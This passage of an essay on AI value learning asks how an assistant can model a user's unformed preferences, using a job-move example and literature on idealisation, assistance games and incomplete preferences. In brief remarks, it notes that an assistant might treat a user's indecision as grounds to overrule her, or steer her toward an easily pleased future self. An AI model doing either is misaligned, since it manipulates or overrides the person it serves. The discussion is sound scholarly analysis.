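1. For each fully specified process, there is a fact about what Mara would prefer after it.
2. Some reasonable processes would leave her preferring to move, and others would leave her preferring to stay.
3. Nothing about Mara beforehand makes one of these processes the correct one.
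4. So whoever picks the process decides which of the two preferences the assistant will learn.

The conclusion is only that learning f(P) is not a neutral way to find out what Mara wants. Her character and circumstances still determine what each process leads to, so the person who picks P does not make up the result. The assistant also does learn something, and can get it wrong.

The first premise needs a small correction, because if P includes some luck, such as the weather on the day she visits, there may only be a probability that Mara would come to favour moving. The assistant might learn that this probability is 70%. That figure describes the process and Mara together, so it would be a mistake to report that she is 70% in favour.

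The third premise needs the most philosophical argument. Carlsmith considers three ways of singling out a correct process. One is to treat full information as special, since someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. He has some sympathy for this, but complete knowledge does not determine how to weigh a career against a partner any more than partial knowledge does.

A second way is to use Mara's own opinion about how to decide. She might trust conclusions that she reaches after a few nights' sleep and a conversation with her sister. This is a meta-preference, a preference about how her preferences may change, and it is a good reason for an assistant to use that process. Mara then chooses the process instead of the designer. But she may be as undecided about how to make up her mind as she is about the job. And if talking to her sister led her to conclude that she should leave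 her partner, she might reasonably begin to doubt her sister.

The third way is to use whatever process she would approve of afterwards. Carlsmith finds this test far too easy to pass. He imagines a novel, free of factual errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. After reading it, an altruist would come to see it as an eye-opener, even though altruists who hadn't read it would still call it brainwashing. Even someone turned into a paperclip maximiser could be grateful for the process that changed him.

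A reader commenting on the essay suggests proceeding in small steps, where the person trusts who they will be after each step to choose the next one. Carlsmith agrees this is a sensible heuristic. The commenter admits that even the simple early steps involve value judgements, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

In practice, an assistant may use a process that nobody consciously chose. If it begins with the salary, lists the career benefits and stops when Mara sounds confident, that process is its P. The designer has fixed the order, the length and the stopping rule, even if they say the system "just learns what users want".

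### Whether reasonable processes converge

The best reply is to deny the second premise. Perhaps the order in which Mara learns things and the people she talks to hardly matter, as long as she avoids obvious errors and thinks for long enough. If every acceptable process leads her to stay, the choice between them is harmless, and she already had a preference that she just hadn't discovered.

On some questions, different acceptable processes would almost certainly reach the same conclusion. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, however much they disagree about other things. Mara would reject a badly paid job in a city she hates after almost any process. An assistant could act only on conclusions that acceptable processes share, which is the rule that extrapolated volition applies between people. Where the processes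 conflict, the comment apparently by Yudkowsky suggests a parliament of possible selves, an idea it credits to Nick Bostrom. Another commenter asks why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when few people think a vote finally settles conflicts between people. Someone would also have to choose the parliament's voting rules.

How much agreement among processes is enough depends on who chooses the process. Suppose nineteen out of twenty acceptable processes lead Mara to stay. A designer who picks one at random will get "stay" 95% of the time, but a recruitment platform that earns a fee when she moves can pick the one that leads her to leave. Broad agreement therefore protects her against a careless choice of process, but protecting her against a self-interested one requires unanimity.

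The reply also needs a standard of acceptability that does not depend on the results. If a researcher rejects processes because they lead to surprising conclusions, the remaining ones will agree only because the researcher removed the exceptions. Sobel's ice-cream testers can work double-blind, so that nobody adjusts the procedure to get the flavour they expected. The corresponding rule would be to list the acceptable processes before seeing where any of them lead.

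Carlsmith raises convergence as a hope and cites no experiment, but researchers could test it. They could recruit people who face similar decisions and randomly assign them to processes that supply the same facts in a different order, through a different medium or with a different conversation partner. Suppose 60% of people prefer to move after P, and 45% after Q. If everyone ends up preferring either to move or to stay, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, at least 15% of people would have reached a different preference under the other process. The true figure could be as high as 95%, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. For the same reason, equal percentages would not prove that each person would reach the same preference under both processes.

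A follow-up would give each group the other group's material. If the gap then closed, the processes would have differed only in what people had taken in so far. If it remained, the path people took would itself affect where they ended up. Researchers could also check whether the gap shrinks when people reflect for a month instead of a day, as it should if their views converge. Asking participants whether they are happy with their own process would be less useful, because a process can easily lead people to approve of it. It would be better to show them another process and where it led other people, then ask whether they see any fault in it.

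The closest evidence is mixed and concerns small things. Practice brought people's prices together for Plott and Zeiler's mugs, but not for Ariely and colleagues' noises. Answers about kidney patients were least stable when the patients scored closely. If reflection behaves the same way, different processes of reflection will mostly agree on lopsided decisions and disagree on close ones, which are the decisions people are most likely to bring to an assistant.

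Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences a partial solution, suitable when a person's preferences change because she learns facts or thinks harder. When her preferences change through drift, or because she deliberately takes up a new way of life, the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones, so we cannot choose between them on that basis.

### The values she already has

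Mara's existing values are a less ambitious target. She valued her work and her life with her partner before the assistant said anything. Her past decisions are evidence of these values, which the assistant can misjudge. Adults' values tend to be stable, so a short conversation is unlikely to change them much. Mara's values therefore meet the conditions for a learning target better than f(P) does, and they clearly matter to her decision.

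They can rule out some options even if they do not settle the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving would score 9 for her work and 3 for her life with her partner, and staying would score 4 and 8. If she gives work a weight of w and her partner a weight of 1 − w, moving comes out ahead only when w is more than a half. Her history might show that w is between 0.3 and 0.7, so either option could be better. A duller local job that scores 3 and 7 is worse than staying whatever w is, so the assistant can drop it. If the new firm would let her work from home most of the week, and that option scores 8 and 7, it beats both moving and staying at every weight in the range. The assistant could then recommend it without knowing how she would trade off the two values.

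Often no such option exists. The numbers also leave out a step, since somebody has to work out what each value implies. Valuing the life with her partner could mean living in the same flat, or it could mean a commitment that would survive two years of seeing each other only at weekends. Mara may never have had to ask which. In Fischhoff's terms, she has basic values but not articulated ones, and a conversation that helps her articulate them may also shape what they imply. The assistant should be more confident that she values her partner than that this value counts against a particular plan.

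It is also unclear which of her existing attitudes should take priority when they conflict. Suppose she wants status but wishes she didn't. An ideal-adviser theorist might disregard the desire for status because she rejects it herself. Carlsmith asks why her wish not to want status should automatically take priority, since both are desires. So her existing values usually narrow the assistant's options without ranking those that remain.

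### No fact until she decides

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks there is sometimes nothing more to find. In work including *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that two options can be *on a par*. Neither is better, but they are not equally good either, since a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other. A person can then commit herself to one option, and her commitment gives her a new reason for it. If Mara commits herself to a life with her partner in the old city, that life becomes the one she has reason to pursue. Drifting into staying because the deadline passed would not be such a commitment.

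Richard Moran reaches a compatible view by a different route in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book on self-knowledge. Someone who asks "What do I want?" may be seeking information about her own mind, or she may be asking what to want, which she answers by looking at the options and making up her mind. If Mara looked only at evidence about herself and concluded, "I'm the sort of person who stays", she would be predicting her behaviour as another person might, without yet having decided anything.

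On this view, the assistant has nothing to learn before Mara decides. It can predict her decision, but the prediction is a poor target. The decision is not independent of the assistant if the assistant takes part in the conversation that leads to it, and hearing the prediction changes Mara's situation. If the assistant tells her "there is an 80% chance that you will stay", it gives her a way to avoid the question. After she decides, the assistant has something to learn, including whether she has committed herself or only let the deadline pass.

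Both philosophers leave room for evidence about oneself, which matters in practice. If Mara imagines turning the job down and notices that she is relieved, the relief may reveal a preference she already had. It would be premature to call her preference unformed before she has tried such exercises. There are also rival explanations of apparent parity. John Broome has argued that in many such cases it is vague which option is better, and other philosophers think there is an answer that nobody knows. Mara would behave much the same way on all of these accounts, so the assistant cannot learn which is true through any amount of dialogue.

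Another worry is that a commitment would be arbitrary if nothing constrained it. Chang replies that a person can create reasons by committing only when her other reasons do not settle the choice, so Mara could not make a terrible job worth taking by committing herself to it. Carlsmith, who borrows Chang's distinction between passively finding one's values and actively making them, thinks that some choices must create values instead of conforming to them. He admits that he cannot fully explain how these choices differ from picking at random, though he notes that they do not leave the person indifferent. The finding that people like an option more after choosing it fits Chang's account, but it fits equally well with the view that people talk themselves into whatever they have done.

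### The self she is growing into

Perhaps the assistant should aim at what Mara will come to value. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and change what she cares about. Her main real-life example is having a first child, and she also imagines becoming a vampire. Before the change, the person cannot know what the new life would be like for her, and she cannot rely on her present preferences to judge it, because they may not last. Paul suggests that the person can choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

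Moving for a job is probably less transformative than having a child, but it could still change what Mara cares about. Suppose that after five years in the new city she would rate moving 8 and staying 5, but after five years at home she would rate moving 5 and staying 8. Either way, she would be grateful for the advice that led her there. "What she will later prefer" then fails on independence, because it depends on the choice the assistant is helping her make. The problem is worse if one future self is easier to please. An assistant that aimed for the highest later rating would steer her towards becoming that person, and the same aim would lead it to steer others towards heroin.

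Reports from people who have moved give some evidence about her possible futures. But people adapt to what they have, so the fact that movers are content does not show that moving was the better choice for someone who has not adapted yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves, but object that nobody knows how to set the weights. They add that the approach treats a person as a series of separate selves rather than as someone with one life to lead.

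Agnes Callard gives the future self a different role in *Aspiration* (2018), a book about how people come to value new things. Her example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student cannot yet say exactly what is good about it, but she senses that there is something to value and that her present grasp of it is inadequate. Callard calls her reasons *proleptic*, meaning that she acts in anticipation of a fuller reason she does not yet have. She has already begun to acquire the value, and she measures her progress against the listener she is trying to become.

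If Mara has spent two years taking evening courses, asking senior colleagues how they lead their teams and feeling dissatisfied with her own caution, the assistant has evidence of an aspiration that it did not create. It could also misread her. Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person pursues something, such as money, whose value she thinks she already understands. Aspirations therefore meet the three conditions fairly well, even though the self they lead to is not yet known.

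Rosati objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, which makes it hard to use them to determine what kind of person she should become. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. This answer also lets the assistant count Mara's aspirations among the things she already cares about, but it does not settle what the assistant should do if she aspires both to lead a team and to be a partner who stays.

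### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means behaving as a good assistant would. It would still learn any preferences the user has, but as information it needs to do its job well.

They describe a good assistant as one that does not presume to know what a person wants or assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard and the options seem incomparable, it helps her make the most informed choice possible and stays agnostic about which option is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them grow or change in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them. It also considers other people, here including Mara's partner.

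These standards meet the three conditions better than any preference of Mara's. They do not depend on what the assistant says to her on Tuesday, people's judgements about good and bad assistance are evidence of them, and the assistant can wrongly believe it helped her well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already train systems this way, whatever they call it. Annotators who compare two language model responses are usually judging which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which outcome they want in their own lives. A learned score can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, but the role standards matter most where people do not readily make such trades.

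The instruction to "stay agnostic" covers how an assistant should behave but leaves open whether Mara should go, so it disappoints anyone who hoped that value learning would produce an answer. It could also become an excuse, because an assistant that calls every difficult question a hard choice will miss preferences that a little more work would have uncovered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to have the final list of standards. They think the people affected should negotiate it, and different groups may want assistants that push more or less.

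An assistant that helps Mara make "the most informed choice possible" still has to choose a process: which facts come first, how to present them and when she has heard enough. On this view of its role, Mara should make those decisions as far as she is able and willing. If the assistant has evidence that people who have just spent a weekend viewing flats tend to favour going, while those who have spent one with old friends tend to favour staying, it can tell her so and ask whether she would like to do both before she replies to the firm.

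## How to represent an unformed preference in a learning model

An assistant can leave a question open only if its model of Mara can record that the question is open. Most learning models can't do this. They start from a list of preferences she might have, give each a probability, and adjust the probabilities as she answers. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the model assumes from the start that she has one of the preferences on the list.

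### How a learner finds a preference that is not there

Suppose the assistant shows Mara pairs of plans, one better for her career and the other better for her life with her partner. It considers two hypotheses, "career first" and "partner first". She picks the career plan with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Before she answers, the assistant gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

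It asks five questions, all of which open by describing the salary. Mara gives four "career" answers and one "partner" answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the hypotheses are now the ratio of how probable each one made those answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{career first} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{partner first} \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{0.8^4 \times 0.2}{0.2^4 \times 0.8} = 4^3 = 64$$

Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of 98.5%. But suppose Mara is undecided, and four times in five she picks whichever plan the question's opening favours. If the questions had opened with her partner, she could just as easily have given four "partner" answers, and the assistant would have been 98.5% confident of the reverse. When every question opens with the salary, an undecided Mara gives at least four "career" answers out of five about 74% of the time. A longer conversation makes the error worse, since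 eight "career" answers out of ten give odds of 4,096 to 1.

The arithmetic is correct, but the list of hypotheses has no entry for an undecided person. The calculation also treats each answer as independent evidence. If Mara says "career" five times, and the last four are only to stay consistent with the first, those four add no evidence, and the odds should be 4 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1.

Recent methods use better statistics but still infer a single underlying preference model. Despite its title, *Preference Construction* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that infers such a model after each answer and plans its questions several steps ahead. It relies on accumulated answers to reduce the effect of cognitive biases, which works when the biases push in different directions. Opening with salary five times pushes the answers in the same direction each time, so accumulating them doesn't remove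 the bias.

### Adding the opening to the model

The obvious repair is a hypothesis called "follows the opening", under which Mara has a 0.8 probability of picking whichever plan the opening favours. The table starts with equal probabilities for the hypotheses and shows how two separate conversations would change them.

| Hypothesis | Five salary openings, four "career" answers | Three openings of each kind, every answer following the opening |
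|---|---|---|
| Career first | 49.6% | 1.5% |
| Partner first | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Follows the opening | 49.6% | 97.0% |

If the assistant uses only salary openings, "career first" and "follows the opening" predict the same answers, so no number of questions can distinguish them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Its output has the same distribution in both worlds, so its probabilities of being right in the two worlds add up to at most one. Here the assistant should favour the career plan in one world and keep the question open in the other.

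The assistant can break the tie by changing the opening. If it follows the five salary questions with one that opens with Mara's partner, and she answers "partner", the probability of "follows the opening" rises from 49.6% to 79%. An assistant with only the two original hypotheses would still be 94% confident in "career first".

Real people will often fall between these hypotheses, leaning one way and being swayed as well. The Bradley–Terry formula can hold both if the designer adds a term for the opening:

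$$P(\text{career}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bz)}}$$

Here *a* is Mara's leaning towards the career plan, *b* is the effect of the opening, and *z* is +1 when the question opens with the salary and −1 when it opens with her partner. If every question opens with the salary, the assistant can estimate only the sum *a* + *b*. It needs both kinds of opening to estimate the two separately. If she answers "career" 90% of the time after salary openings and 60% after partner openings, *a* is about 1.3 and *b* about 0.9, so opening with her partner weakens her leaning without reversing it.

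Once the assistant is 97% confident that Mara's answers follow the question's opening, more questions of this kind will tell it nothing about what she wants. Under that hypothesis, the opening alone determines how likely each answer is. She might secretly rank career higher, secretly rank her partner higher, or have no ranking. All three cases predict the same answers, so if they start out equally probable, they will still be equally probable after a thousand questions. The assistant chooses the openings, so it can predict her answers 80% of the time without knowing which case is true.

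*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that, with enough data, an AI system could in principle learn to replicate how people respond to hard choices, but it could not learn from that data what they value when no preference underlies the response.

The estimate of *a* has a similar weakness. It equals Mara's preference only if her true leaning is midway between her leanings after the two kinds of opening, and we can't tell from her answers whether it is. For example, the salary openings may distract her while the partner openings remind her of what she cares about.

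### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. From her reward function, the planner produces her policy π = *p*(*R*), which is her behaviour in every situation. An observer who sees only the policy has to work out both *R* and *p*.

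Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it for any reward function *R* and policy π, choose a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. More observation does not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the observer does on her behalf, some compatible reward function makes its regret (the reward she loses compared with the best available policy) at least half of the worst possible.

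A planner that ignores its input is an absurd explanation of a person, and the usual way to exclude absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and this is just how she behaves.
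- She wants exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and she is perfectly irrational.

Each of these explanations takes only a few lines of code beyond a description of Mara's behaviour, which every correct explanation must also generate. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of about the same length that produces the same behaviour by reversing the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Simplicity therefore cannot determine whether Mara wants her partner to be happy or miserable.

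These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest. The further claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a sensible explanation needs a lot of detail, such as why an anchor shifts what people offer for chocolate more than what they offer for wine.

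The hypothesis that Mara wants nothing is absurd as a description of her whole life, but it is nearly true of two plans between which she has not yet formed a preference. If a designer rules it out everywhere to avoid the theorem, the assistant loses a hypothesis it needs for this case. The hypothesis is still inexact, because a reward of zero for both plans represents her as indifferent rather than undecided.

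### Replies to the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want, and they often agree even though the theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how others go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because no amount of observation can establish them. Replies to the theorem differ mainly in which assumptions they add.

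Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a perfect planner for one reward behaves exactly like a perfectly irrational planner for its opposite. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. In tests on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that represented the planner was inaccurate, which hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need to combine data with known human biases for the foreseeable future.

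An assistant could use Shah and colleagues' idea by measuring how far openings sway Mara on questions where it knows what she wants, then correcting her other answers. But on a settled question, such as whether she would accept weekend work, the opening should hardly matter, so a correction measured there would be too small for the question of moving. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, and here the bias probably depends on what the assistant is trying to learn.

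A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole who could head for either of two rewards. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows the observer what she wants. Similarly, if the assistant knows that openings sway Mara, a "partner" answer after a salary opening is better evidence than one after a partner opening.

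Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming *resource rationality*, the idea that many biases result from sensible use of limited time and attention. This limits which planners are plausible, and they think it may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail. It also gives more weight to decisions a person makes after longer thought. If haste explains why Mara follows the opening, the effect should shrink as she takes more time. If it doesn't, her preference is more likely to be unformed. But time alone is a crude measure of thought. In the kidney studies, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual view, so a learner that gave more weight to slow answers would have favored the exceptions.

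Another approach is to look at how the person decides. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls instead of folding in a poker game against Bob. She might want his money and think her cards are better, or she might want to flatter him and think he will win. Her decision process could show which is true, because it would rely on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. But this works only if the observer knows what the variables in that process mean, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

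The assistant can also ask Mara whether she has decided. The proof about identical records doesn't rule this out, since a reliable statement from her can distinguish two worlds that her choices cannot. The choice-blindness experiments show why such statements are not always reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Still, the model needs a place to record "I haven't made up my mind", because the assistant could never get that evidence from "career" and "partner" answers.

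### When the person knows her own reward

Designers most often add the assumption that the person knows what she wants and acts on it. In the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this assumption keeps the mathematics manageable. In general, when two players each know things that the other does not, an optimal strategy may depend on everything each has seen. In this game, θ is the only private information, and the human receives all of it before the first move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot therefore needs to track only the state of the world and its own probabilities for θ. The two-player problem reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and value of θ.

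If Mara were still finding out what she wants, each new experience would give her more private information, and this argument would no longer apply. Adding "undecided" to the possible values of θ would not help much, because the game needs a reward for every outcome under every θ, and nobody can say what reward an undecided Mara gets from moving.

Later versions have extended the game in other directions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales it from around ten or fewer possible goals in earlier studies to about 10<sup>400</sup>, but the human still knows her goal and acts on it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), her preference can change between rounds, but she has one in every round and chooses her action by it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it critical that the human knows the objective and the robot does not. These extensions can represent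 people whose goals are more complicated or change over time, but not someone who has yet to form a preference.

### When the person is still learning what she likes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows her reward. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of trial and error, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out with its own unknown probability, and the player must balance trying new arms against returning to the best one so far. In the assistive version, the human requests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the human sees the payout. For example, Mara might ask for another weekend at home, the assistant might book a weekend in the new city instead, and only she would know how much she enjoyed it.

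If the human already knows which arm is best and only occasionally requests another by mistake, the robot can pull the arm she has requested most often. Its expected total loss then stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail with a learner who always requests the arm that has given her the best results so far. One bad weekend in the city could lead Mara to ask for home, the assistant would count the request as evidence that she prefers home, and they would never try the city again. Chan and colleagues prove that in some games the pair gets stuck like this with positive probability. A robot that allows for learning can avoid this by trying every arm itself from time to time, less often as the game goes on, and otherwise pulling the arm she has requested most.

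They also simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds, using five strategies for a human who is still learning the payouts. When the robot assumed that she already knew the payouts, its estimate of them after five requests was worse than its starting guess for three of the five strategies, and its help left her worse off than no help for four. A learner who usually requests the best arm so far received almost four fewer payouts per game with this robot than with no help, and about two more with a robot that had the correct model.

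A person who learns less well alone can be easier to help. One strategy repeats an arm after a payout and switches at random after a failure. Someone who uses it never settles on the best arm, but the robot can infer from each request exactly whether the last pull paid out. With the robot's help, this strategy averaged 3.5 fewer payouts than always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 for the best strategy without help. Similarly, Mara's honest reaction to each weekend may be more useful to the assistant than a carefully reasoned plan. However, all the humans were simulated, and a robot with the wrong model of how a person learns could do harm.

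There are also theoretical limits on how much an observer can infer from such a person. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches her without intervening. They first assumed only that the average reward she loses through mistakes shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her last choice, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much better one option is than another. To learn that, the observer has to assume more about how she errs. If she picks better-looking options more often according to a known formula, and her estimates approach the truth, the observer can infer the rewards from how often she chooses each option. So if the assistant knows only that Mara's choices improve, it could learn that she prefers staying without learning how large a pay rise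 would change her mind.

Both models fit undiscovered preferences well because the payouts exist from the beginning, and experience reveals them to the human and then to the robot. With an unformed preference, there may be no payout yet to reveal, and a year in the new city could change what Mara enjoys. Other models let the AI system's actions change the reward function or, as in *Beyond expert users*, let the set of features a person has preferences about grow during the conversation.

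### Sets of utility functions

Economists can represent a person who has no ranking yet by dropping the completeness axiom, so that some pairs of options stay unranked. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that if her preferences obey the other usual axioms, a single utility function can still agree with every ranking she does have. But the function gives every option a number, so it also ranks the pairs she leaves unranked, and no one can tell from the numbers which rankings are hers.

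Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this by using a set of utility functions, *U*. One option is at least as good as another for her exactly when every function in the set agrees:

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \geq u(B) \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

For gambles, *u* stands for expected utility. The model ranks a pair only if all the functions in the set agree on the order, and otherwise leaves it unranked. The person's preferences determine the set uniquely in a precise sense, so the designer cannot choose it freely.

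The earlier invented scores for Mara's work and her life with her partner (9 and 3 for moving, 4 and 8 for staying) have this form, with one utility function for each weight on work between 0.3 and 0.7. Staying scores higher at a weight of 0.3 (6.8 to 4.8), and moving scores higher at 0.7 (7.2 to 5.2), so the set does not rank moving against staying. It still ranks the duller local job below staying.

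A Bayesian learner could instead treat every weight in the same range, 0.3 to 0.7, as equally likely to be the true one. Moving and staying would then both have an expected score of 6, which looks like indifference. If the firm added a small bonus that raised the score for moving by 0.1, the Bayesian learner would rank moving higher, at 6.1 to 6. The set of weights would still leave the two unranked, because at a weight of 0.3 staying scores 6.8 and moving scores 4.9. If Mara is as torn after the bonus as she was before, the set describes her better.

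Amartya Sen drew a distinction in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that shows what an assistant can do with such a set. An option is *best* if it is at least as good as every alternative, and *undominated* if no alternative is better. With complete preferences the two coincide, but among moving, staying and the duller job, Mara has no best option and two undominated ones. Sen's illustration is Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot decide between two haystacks. If the ass cannot rank the haystacks, neither is best, but either is better than starving. An assistant that searches only for a best option will keep questioning Mara when there is none to find, or settle on one because its model cannot represent options that are neither ranked nor equally good.

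Forcing an answer can also make the assistant less likely to defer to the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an assistance game in which the human sends the robot her preferences and the robot decides whether to act or defer to her. If she must choose between options she cannot compare, she may choose at random, and so choose differently when the same pair comes up again. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will classify this reversal as irrational. In these games, a robot has less reason to defer to a person when it is confident about what she wants and considers her irrational. The assistant could therefore treat Mara's honest indecision as a reason to overrule her.

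*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) lets people answer that two options are incomparable and trains on that answer. Its model scores each option on several objectives and learns how the differences between scores affect the chance of each answer. For Mara, moving scores 5 higher than staying on work and 5 lower on her partner, so the model could learn that people usually call options with such a difference incomparable. But people also give that answer when the question is ambiguous or they lack information. Because the model assumes that the underlying scores already exist, it is better at representing a conflict between Mara's values than a value whose implications she has yet to work out.

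A set of utility functions can represent which comparisons are unsettled, but it does not explain why Mara's answers change. The hypothesis that her answers follow the question's opening explains them, but it does not identify which plans she would reject under any opening. An assistant could combine the two by narrowing the set only when a ranking stays the same after the opening changes. If Mara rejects the duller job whether the question starts with the salary or with her partner, the assistant drops every utility function that favours that job. If her answers about moving and staying follow the opening, it keeps weights on both sides of one half, however many answers she gives. If she then decides to stay, and her answer is the same under both openings, it can drop the weights that favour moving.

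This rule is cautious, but the designer still has to decide which variations a ranking must hold under. If the assistant varies only the opening, it may treat as settled a ranking that a different wording would reverse. If it requires agreement under every possible wording, it may be left with almost none of Mara's preferences to use.

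## Choosing what to ask, show and explain

An assistant has to decide what to say to Mara next even when its model doesn't settle the choice between moving and staying. When a request lacks a detail, assistants usually ask a clarifying question. This works well when Mara knows the answer, as she does for "Would you work at weekends?", but poorly for "How much independence would you want in the new role?" if she has only ever had one manager and has never thought about it.

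### When the person cannot answer

If Mara says she doesn't know, the assistant has used a turn and learned only that. If she invents an answer to be helpful, the assistant may record it as a preference and look for jobs that match it. Rewording the question won't help her, because she needs something to compare or some fact about the job.

In *DiscoverLLM*'s example of the problem, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft doesn't sound right, so she asks for a "unique tone", but can't describe it when the assistant asks. An emotional version is too much for her, and a toned-down one is too distant. Only then does she realise she wants an essay that reveals something personal while staying emotionally restrained. The two failed versions helped because they erred in opposite directions, which showed her that she wanted something in between.

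An assistant could create the same contrast for Mara by describing one job where she decides everything herself and another where a manager checks her work daily. It could also show her real examples, such as flats in three parts of the new city. Sometimes she needs an explanation instead. If part of her pay comes as shares that she loses if she leaves within four years, she can't say whether that is acceptable until someone tells her how such schemes work.

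*ACCORD*, the benchmark with simulated shoppers and travellers, compares preferences that a question can bring out with preferences that it can't. On shopping tasks, five models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on preferences that the simulated user would state if asked, but only between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences that the user would reveal only after the agent mentioned the relevant feature. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 100 shopping tasks contain only about 35 preferences of the second kind. Some preferences of this kind also look already formed and merely unstated. In one sample task, a traveller refuses to fly with three named airlines but says so only if the agent raises the subject. A real traveller would have known that from the start.

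Asking more questions did not close the gap. When the researchers also had the models state before each step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences, the stronger models behaved much as before. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked so many more questions that its completion rate on the travel tasks fell from 100% to 57%.

### Letting the model write the questions

Choosing better questions can still help a lot. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced *generative active task elicitation*, in which a language model writes each question after reading the person's earlier answers. Older active learning methods also adapt to the answers, but they choose from a fixed pool of examples for the person to label. Someone who says she likes articles about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve her serve, and a model that writes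 its own questions can ask which.

Li and colleagues express the aim as minimising, on average across people,

$$\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat{f}(s))$$

Here *s* is the record of the conversation, and *C* is the effort it took the person, for example in words typed. The function *f* is her preferences, *f̂*(*s*) is the model's prediction of them from the record, and *A* measures how much the two differ. The weights α and β set how much effort is justified for greater accuracy. A better conversation can improve the prediction, but the formula does not allow the conversation to change *f*.

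Li and colleagues told the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could, rather than optimising this formula directly. The question took one of three forms: an invented case for the person to judge, a yes-or-no question, or an open question, such as what hobbies she has and why they appeal to her. They had first tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or went off the subject by following up on the latest answer.

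The experiment had 388 participants and three tasks, which concerned the articles a person would read, when they think it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they consider valid email addresses. Each participant spent up to five minutes on elicitation, which for the comparison groups meant writing a description of their preferences or, in the article task, labelling real examples. Participants then judged a set of test cases (16 articles, 28 thefts or 54 addresses). GPT-4 read the record of each person's elicitation and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. Li and colleagues scored each method by how much probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers and how quickly that probability rose.

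Open questions did better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for the moral question. The advantage was mostly speed, since the differences in final scores after five minutes were not always statistically significant. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. Mixtral, an open-source model, did about as well as GPT-4 on the articles, so the method does not depend on one model, though both are now old.

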